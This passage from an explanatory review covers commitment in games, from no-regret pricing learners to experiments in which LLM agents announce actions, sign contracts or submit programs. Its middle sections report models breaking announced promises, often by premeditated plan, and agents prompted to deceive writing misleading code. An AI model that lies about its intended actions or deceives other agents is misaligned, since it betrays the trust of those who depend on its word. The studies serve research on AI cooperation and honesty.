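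Earlier work had proposed testing whether a pricing algorithm is competitive by checking that it has no swap regret, because prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers pass this test. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices need not fall that far if only one seller passes. They also prove that two mean-based learners end up at competitive prices, although the time bound in their proof includes a factor of 20⁶⁰ for a grid of just 20 prices. These results are theoretical and cover only two sellers and a fixed number of sales. They show that banning threats wouldn't guarantee low prices, but not how often real sellers end up with high prices in this way.

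### How long does a fixed policy lead?

A no-regret learner responds to the leader's past play, so the leader can keep its influence for a while after abandoning its policy. If the leader in Conitzer's game has played U 49% of the time for 10,000 rounds, the learner's total payoff from R would be about 200 higher than from L. If the leader then plays U every time, a learner that picks the action with the higher total keeps playing R for about 200 rounds, and the leader gains 0.51 per round, or 102 in total. Then the learner switches to L and the leader gets 1 per round instead of 2.49. This erases the gain in about 70 rounds, so the leader benefits from abandoning the policy only if the game ends before then.

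A follower that looks ahead won't wait for the totals to change. If it knows that the leader can choose again in the next round, it works out what the leader will want to do then, which in Conitzer's game is always U. Brown and MacKay build this reasoning into their 2019 model. When a firm can revise its algorithm, its rival ignores the current algorithm and treats the firm's price as a fresh decision. The algorithm influences the rival only between revisions, so a leader that revises it more often has less influence.

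Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that an agent can treat other agents as part of its environment if their policies are frozen, but not if they are learning too. A leader that starts adjusting to the learner's replies gives up the fixed policy that made it the leader. If the learner's owner then replaces the learner with a fixed policy, the original leader becomes the follower.

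## Do current AI agents keep and use commitments?

The learners in the previous section follow explicit rules, so a leader can work out how they will respond. Nobody can work out the responses of the large language models behind most of today's AI agents in this way, so researchers put these agents into small games to study how they treat promises, contracts and rivals' code. In some experiments, the agents could only announce what they would do. In others, the game software enforced their agreements, or the agents submitted programs to play for them.

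### Announcements that nothing enforces

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Five agents played the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their intended actions one after another, each seeing the earlier announcements, and chose their actual actions in private. After the round, they saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and gave each other trust scores that went into the next round's planning.

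The study covered six games. All five agents used the same model in 18 combinations of game and model, and one or two agents used a different model in another 108. Each combination had 20 repeats. The table shows how often agents in the single-model groups did not do what they had announced.

| Game | What each agent decides | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma** | Whether to order a cheap or expensive dish when the bill is split equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
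| **El Farol Bar** | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| **Tragedy of the Commons** | How many fish to take from a lake that collapses if overfished | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | Whether to do a job that someone has to do | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| **Public Goods** | How many of 5 tokens to put into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
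| **Weakest Link** | How much effort to put into a project that pays according to the lowest effort | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In their conclusion, Shi and colleagues give a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but the 0% is Claude's and the 98.6% is Llama's.

The announcements were cheap talk, because nothing tied an agent to what it had said. The study therefore measures honesty and cannot show whether the agents would gain from a binding commitment. Such a commitment would have helped in the Volunteer's Dilemma. If at least one of the five agents volunteers, each volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1, but if nobody does, they all get −5. In the first round, no agent volunteered in any of the all-Llama groups, although 98% had announced that they would. An agent that believes the others' promises does best to break its own. If one agent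 could have bound itself to volunteering, it would have earned 0 and the others 1, instead of −5 each.

### Dishonest cooperators and honest defectors

An agent can break its announcement without being selfish. In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the agent that orders it and costs 8, while the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. Choosing the expensive dish adds 5 to an agent's enjoyment and only 1.2 to its share of the bill, so it is strictly dominant. But if everyone orders it, each agent gets 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

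GPT-5.2 agents almost always announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, earning 2.00 on average. Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. The two models broke their announcements about equally often, but only GPT-5.2 agents harmed the others by doing so.

Honesty can also improve without any gain in cooperation. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of this game, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. They mostly stopped hiding that they would order the expensive dish, but they kept ordering it, so their average payoff stayed at or very close to 2.00.

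In the Public Goods game, the pool grows by half before the agents share it equally. A group's average payoff is therefore 5 plus half the average contribution, so the average contribution can be calculated from the payoff. By the last round, GPT-5.2 agents broke only 5% of their announcements and contributed almost nothing, about 0.06 tokens each. Claude agents broke 8% and contributed about 2.1 tokens.

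The Weakest Link game gives agents the least reason to lie, because an agent gains nothing when others put in more effort than it does. Claude agents kept all their announcements and earned 5.00, the maximum. GPT-5.2 agents broke 57% of their announcements in the first round and averaged 0.62 over the whole game, so they failed to use announcements even where it was safe to believe them.

### Did the agents plan to break their word?

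Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if the agent had privately planned a different action from the one it announced. In the settings where agents broke announcements most often, over 90% of the broken announcements were premeditated. More than half were premeditated in 13 of the 17 single-model settings that had any broken announcements. The main exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% were premeditated. When those agents broke an announcement, they had usually announced what they planned to do, then changed course after seeing the others' announcements.

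The private plans are weaker evidence than they look. A plan is text that the model writes on request, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reflect the computation that produces the action. The prompt also contained separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say in public, which may have suggested that the answers could differ. Each agent saw its plan again before announcing and before acting. A model that was only keeping its writing consistent would follow that plan, so the set-up may have raised the share of premeditated cases.

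### What happened when models met

In groups that mixed models, Llama usually had the largest losses in the Diner's Dilemma. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so in any round an agent that orders the expensive dish gets exactly 5 more than one that orders the cheap dish. The average payoffs therefore show how often each model ordered the expensive dish.

| Group | Llama's payoff | The others' payoff | Llama orders expensive | The others order expensive |
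|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One Llama announcing first, four GPT-5.2** | 0.82 | 2.37 | 69% | 100% |
| **One Llama announcing last, four GPT-5.2** | 0.23 | 2.68 | 42% | 91% |
| **One Llama announcing first, four Claude** | 0.02 | 2.62 | 48% | 100% |
| **One Llama announcing last, four Claude** | −0.10 | 2.67 | 44% | 99% |
| **Two Llamas, three Claude** | 0.64 | 3.34 | 42% | 96% |
| **Two Llamas, three GPT-5.2** | 4.38 | 1.53 | 67% | 10% |

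Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats other agents' announcements as binding and adjusts to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. That would explain why the only Llama agent in a group did worse when it announced last, after reading four promises to order the cheap dish.

Other results fit this explanation poorly. In the all-Llama groups, each agent saw the others announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway, so it was not following their announcements. When a single Llama agent announced first in a group of Claude agents, its orders matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. Llama may just have had a habit of ordering the cheap dish.

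The last row of the table doesn't fit either account. Adding a second Llama turned a loss of 1.55 relative to the GPT-5.2 agents into a gain of 2.85, and the GPT-5.2 agents went from always ordering the expensive dish to almost never ordering it. Either the GPT-5.2 agents behave very differently when there are two Llamas, or the published figures contain an error. Someone should repeat this condition before relying on it.

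Groups that mixed only Claude and GPT-5.2 had almost no payoff gap, because all the agents ordered the expensive dish. Shi and colleagues report that a lone Claude and the GPT-5.2 agents around it were truthfully announcing this choice by the fourth round. But in their ten-round averages, 44% of Claude's announcements and 66% of GPT-5.2's were deceptive when Claude announced first. If everyone had been honest from the fourth round on, only the first three rounds could have included deception, so neither figure could exceed 30%.

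Large gaps also appeared in the El Farol game, although the paper's main text describes them as minimal. A lone Claude that announced last among four Llamas averaged 8.55 by going to the bar, while the Llamas averaged about 0.04 because they mostly stayed home. Claude's choice didn't directly lower the Llamas' payoffs, since an agent that stays home gets 0 no matter who goes. In the all-Llama groups, nearly every agent announced that it would go and then stayed home, leaving the bar empty when two of them could have earned 10 each.

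OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all released successors to these three models. The rates and payoff gaps describe the older versions, and the pattern of losses in the Diner's Dilemma depends heavily on one version of Llama.

### Contracts and mediators that do bind

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave agents ways to make cooperation enforceable and compared these mechanisms with repeated play. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B. They instructed every agent to maximize its own points in four games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each has a reason to defect.

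In the experiment's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The contracts require payments between the players for particular actions. For example, a contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay that player 2. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector would earn 2 instead of 0, so each player would do best by cooperating whatever the other did.

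A mediator is a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan everyone can read. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 if the other player also delegates, and otherwise earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

The agents had to design these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a contract or mediator, and they voted on which proposal would be available when they played. The players also had to accept a contract for it to apply. Tewolde and colleagues describe a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each player promises unilaterally do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

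The researchers also tested repetition and reputation, neither of which binds the agents. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, they met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's recent behavior. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

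| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' own records and their earlier partners' records** | 0.23 | — |
| **Reputation, with partners' own records only** | 0.32 | — |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement, all the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

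Contracts recovered 80% of the possible gain, compared with 59% for repetition. This advantage is less certain than the averages suggest, because results varied a lot between games and each combination of models played only three times. The advantage also depends partly on the weakest models. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, even when this could not hurt them. GPT-4o earned only 0.24 in the mediator games, while Gemini earned about 0.86 with and without reasoning.

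The last column comes from a population simulation like the one Duclaux and colleagues ran. In it, the differences between contracts, mediators and repetition almost disappeared because models that played badly were eliminated, not because any individual model learned to cooperate. The result suggests that capable agents that meet repeatedly may not need a binding contract, and that binding arrangements are more useful in a mixed population.

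Contracts could also divide the gains unequally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games.

Most models could write a workable contract for a simple game. In the Public Goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did, as did 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rate was only 50% to 67% for most models in a game where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the return. But agents needed only one good proposal, and in most settings at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

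The software carried out every contract, so no agent could break one, hide its assets or send a different agent instead. The experiment therefore shows that agents can design and use binding commitments when a reliable device already exists, but it does not test whether any real device would be as reliable.

GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, broke nearly all its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but scored 0.83 on Tewolde and colleagues' scale when contracts were available. The games and instructions differ, but theory would predict this contrast for a player that cares only about its own payoff. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the advantage of contracts may grow or shrink as weaker models fall out of use.

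### Repetition worked better than reputation

Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts, mediators, repetition and the more detailed form of reputation can support full cooperation in equilibrium if repeated interaction is likely enough to continue. The AI agents came much closer to full cooperation with a fixed partner than with changing ones. In the reputation games, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet.

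Agents also cooperated less when the record included how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, even though this information can help distinguish a selfish defection from a justified punishment. The models may have had trouble using a long history.

Varying the chance of another round between 70% and 90% had little effect on cooperation with a fixed partner. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner will punish a single defection forever does best to cooperate whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%. Cooperation can therefore be rational at every setting tested, so the small effect doesn't show that the agents ignored the future. In the reputation games, however, agents cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what their incentives suggest.

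### Can language models tell what a program will do?

Agents can also commit by submitting readable programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models understand such programs. They asked models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

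OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct on the original code. Its accuracy was 88.0% with the programs' revealing names replaced and 84.2% with every name in the code scrambled, so it was not just recognizing names such as "tit for tat". Some models needed to reason step by step before answering to do well. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40.2% to 79.7% when it did so. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

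In a simple model, this 88% accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose a player in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperates only if it judges that the other player's program will cooperate. It judges correctly with probability *a*, whichever kind of program it faces. Against this player, a program that cooperates earns 3*a* on average, and one that defects earns *a* + 5(1 − *a*) = 5 − 4*a*. Cooperating therefore earns more than defecting if *a* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88% accuracy, cooperating earns 2.64 and defecting earns 1.48.

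But this would require a harder judgment than the test does. All the programs faced an opponent that always cooperates, so a correct answer doesn't show that a model can tell a conditional cooperator from a program it could exploit. Nobody wrote the programs to fool a language model, either. o4-mini is no longer a leading model, so its score is weak evidence of how well current models would do on a harder version.

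### Programs written for a rival to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs and play them against each other. Each agent used the open-weight model Kimi-K2 to describe a strategy in words, turn it into Python code and submit the program to play ten moves of a game. Each program could read its opponent's code while running. The agents then saw the results and their opponent's program before writing new programs. This continued for ten rounds of programming, and each pairing had ten separate runs.

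One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for collecting a coin of its own color and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of that color. The researchers gave agents one of three goals: maximize their score, maximize it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximize it using deception where useful.

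The agents' goals affected the programs they wrote. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's approach. Deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses more often than the others, and only they regularly wrote misleading code. One deceptive agent wrote a Coin Game program that simulated the opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing. GPT-4o classified the programs, so these results also depend on how accurately it did so.

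Deceptive agents did not outscore their opponents by much, although both they and the plain score-maximizers exploited cooperative agents to some degree. In simulated populations where successful goals spread, the plain score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive goal, depending on the starting mix.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria, but the populations contained only three goals. In a true program equilibrium, no player could gain by switching to any other program, including those that none of these agents wrote.

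Reading code may also have contributed less to cooperation than the design suggests. Programs inspected their opponents most in the first round of programming and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs like tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation without reading code. Separating the effect of reading code from that of repeated play would require a comparison group whose programs stay hidden, or a game with only one move. The population results also come from a single model that its developer has since replaced.

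### Writing a program in response to another

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), two agents took turns writing a program in response to the other's current one. On each turn, o4-mini read the other agent's program, wrote a response and revised it using error messages and the results of trial games. The finished programs did not read each other during play. Each was a fixed policy, and the agent writing next responded to it as a follower responds to a leader.

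In all the games Lin and colleagues tested, the agents had shared interests, so neither could gain by misleading or exploiting the other. In three of the games, each player chose from three actions, and a table gave the payoff, which was the same for both. The agents quickly found the best outcome in each of these. One of the three games gives both players the following payoffs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
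| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Responding to the other program doesn't guarantee a payoff of 11. If the column player starts with C, the row player's best response is C, for a payoff of 5. The column player then switches to B for 6, and the row player switches to B for 7. Neither can get more than 7 by switching alone, so they never reach 11. The agents in the experiment reached 11 immediately, which suggests that o4-mini may have picked the best cell from the payoff table instead of relying on the other agent's code.

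The agents had more trouble with a grid game in which both had to stand next to each piece of food to collect it. Some attempts came close to the best score of about 0.55, but the average score fluctuated and fell in later stages. Lin and colleagues therefore kept the pair of programs from the sixteenth revision, which had scored highest. Choosing the pair with the highest combined score makes sense for agents with a shared goal, but agents with conflicting interests might not agree to it.
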